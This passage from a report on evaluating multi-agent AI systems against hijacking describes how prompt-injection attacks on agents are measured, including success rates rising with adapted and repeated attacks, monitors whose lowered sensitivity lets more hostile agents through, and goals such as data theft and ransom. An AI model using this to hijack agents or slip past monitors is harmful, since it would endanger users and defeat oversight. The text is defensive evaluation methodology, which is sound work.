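Long-running attacks have had even less attention. Chu reviewed 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up from one session to the next, although some individual studies test whether hostile text survives in memory. Chu classified the papers without a second reader.

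### What to report besides successful attacks

The tester should report how many ordinary tasks the system completes with and without the defence, and how many it still completes during an attack. A defence can also have drawbacks that these counts don't reflect. For example, ORBIT's monitor barely changed the agents' scores on harmless tasks, but reviewing all its false alarms could take a lot of work.

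An evaluation should report results at several monitor sensitivity settings, because a single setting can make the same monitor look either very safe or very convenient. When Hagag and colleagues made a monitor less sensitive, the false alarms disappeared, but a lone hostile agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

An evaluation should also state how hard the attacker tried. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, showed why in tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how testers developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and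 banking settings, so the attackers didn't need detailed knowledge of each one.

An evaluation should also measure how the success rate changes with repeated attempts. When CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the rise was much smaller than it would have been if the attempts were independent, because some attacks kept failing.

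With enough attempts, someone will probably break any current model. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues drew on, every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 models. The models still differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. An evaluation should therefore measure how much effort it takes to break a model, since knowing whether anyone has broken it is no longer informative.

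An average over different harms can also mislead. The five goals behind the 57% ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often than average, but argues that the consequences still make this a serious risk. Reporting a rate for each harm is better than reporting a single weighted score, because companies will disagree about the weights.

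For detection, an evaluation should measure the time between the attacker's entry and the alarm. It should also count how many attacks the monitor caught, and how many it caught before the damage became irreversible. Suppose a monitor detects eight of the 12 leaks in the invented example, on average one minute after the database agent read the instruction. Reporting only "detection within a minute" would hide the four leaks it missed. If the email always left after 20 seconds, an alarm after one minute would also be too late to stop it.

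Few evaluations measure recovery, although Yang and colleagues say that claims about a defence should cover it. A tester could keep a copy of the system that was never exposed to the attack, then compare the two systems' files, memories and permissions after the clean-up. Giving both systems the same ordinary tasks could reveal effects of a poisoned summary that the comparison missed. Erasing everything would pass this test, so the tester also needs to report how much legitimate work the clean-up destroyed.

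### The cost of testing, and the risk of publishing

An evaluation cannot practically test every combination of conditions. Combining ORBIT's five families of scenarios, four kinds of threat, four arrangements of agents and five defence options (including no defence) with seven models would make 2,800 conditions. At 200 attacked runs per condition, that is 560,000 runs, not counting harmless runs for comparison. Hagag and colleagues tested about 90 conditions.

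The cost of testing can justify making narrower claims, but it is a weak reason to skip the comparison that a claim depends on. A builder who wants to know whether an orchestrator adds risk needs to test only two conditions, not 2,800. Small exploratory tests can also show which larger experiments are worth paying for, as they did for Jain and colleagues, as long as the larger experiment uses new runs.

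Better statistics may help a little. NIST AI 800-3 describes a family of statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in benchmark results more precisely than current techniques. NIST demonstrated them on 22 language models and three general benchmarks, so their value for rare security failures is unproven.

Publishing a thorough evaluation can also help attackers, because an input that succeeded in the test can be used in real attacks until the developer fixes the weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore leave working attack text and step-by-step procedures out of their survey. Jain and colleagues released their scenarios, code and transcripts so that others could build on them, but the secrets were invented and the actions were simulated.

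If an evaluation withholds its attacks, readers can't tell whether a defence is strong or the attacks were weak. A reasonable compromise is to publish the tasks, the definition of success and the counts at each stage, but give the attack text only to the affected developers and to independent testers who can vouch for its quality. Restricting the text would also make it harder for developers to train their models on the test, deliberately or by accident.

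### What official guidance recommends

CAISI still offers the most specific official advice on testing agents against hijacking. It recommends improving shared test frameworks, adapting attacks to the system, reporting results for each kind of harm and allowing repeated attempts. The recommendations are sound, but CAISI derived them from tests of single agents, and they don't include comparing one agent with several.

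NIST's work on multi-agent systems is at an earlier stage. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, and in October 2026 it still listed multi-agent systems as a proposed use case. The title uses "super intelligence" because US agencies now write that instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026.

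A draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index of them. Shared names for attacks would make it easier to tell whether two evaluations tested the same thing. But the draft sets out terminology to inform later standards and practice guides, and is not a test procedure.

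General guidance on evaluation largely does not address the problem. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, intended to make test results valid, transparent and reproducible. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excludes both red-teaming and agentic evaluations. It says many of its practices still apply to agents, but that agents raise extra questions, such as how to design the software around the model.

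NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closest to covering detection and recovery. It recommends scoring the severity of incidents, checking that monitors work, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before agents resume work. However, it addresses agents that take significant actions without instruction, and it counts an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a hijacked workflow falls outside its main definition. Its advice on evidence and containment would still be useful after a hijacking.

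On 10 November, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide for builders and defenders. It covers assurance testing alongside secure design, access controls and protection while agents run, for both single agents and groups of agents.

### What a report should contain

An evaluation of a multi-agent system should state:

- **System:** the number of agents, their models and versions, who can contact whom, each agent's tools and permissions, and whether members can join or leave.
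- **Attacker:** where the attacker starts, what they know and can alter, how many attempts they get, and whether they learn from failures.
- **Harm:** the exact event that counts as success, who or what checks it, and a separate rate for each kind of harm.
- **Stages:** how many runs reached each step on the way to the harm, with the total number of runs and 95% intervals.
- **Comparison:** the result for a matched single agent or a changed link, and everything the tester kept the same.
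- **Ordinary work:** tasks completed with and without the defence and the attack, and the number of false alarms.
- **Aftermath:** how many attacks the system detected and how quickly, how many it stopped in time, and how the tester confirmed that it was secure again.
- **Withheld material:** what the authors left out for safety, and who can examine it.
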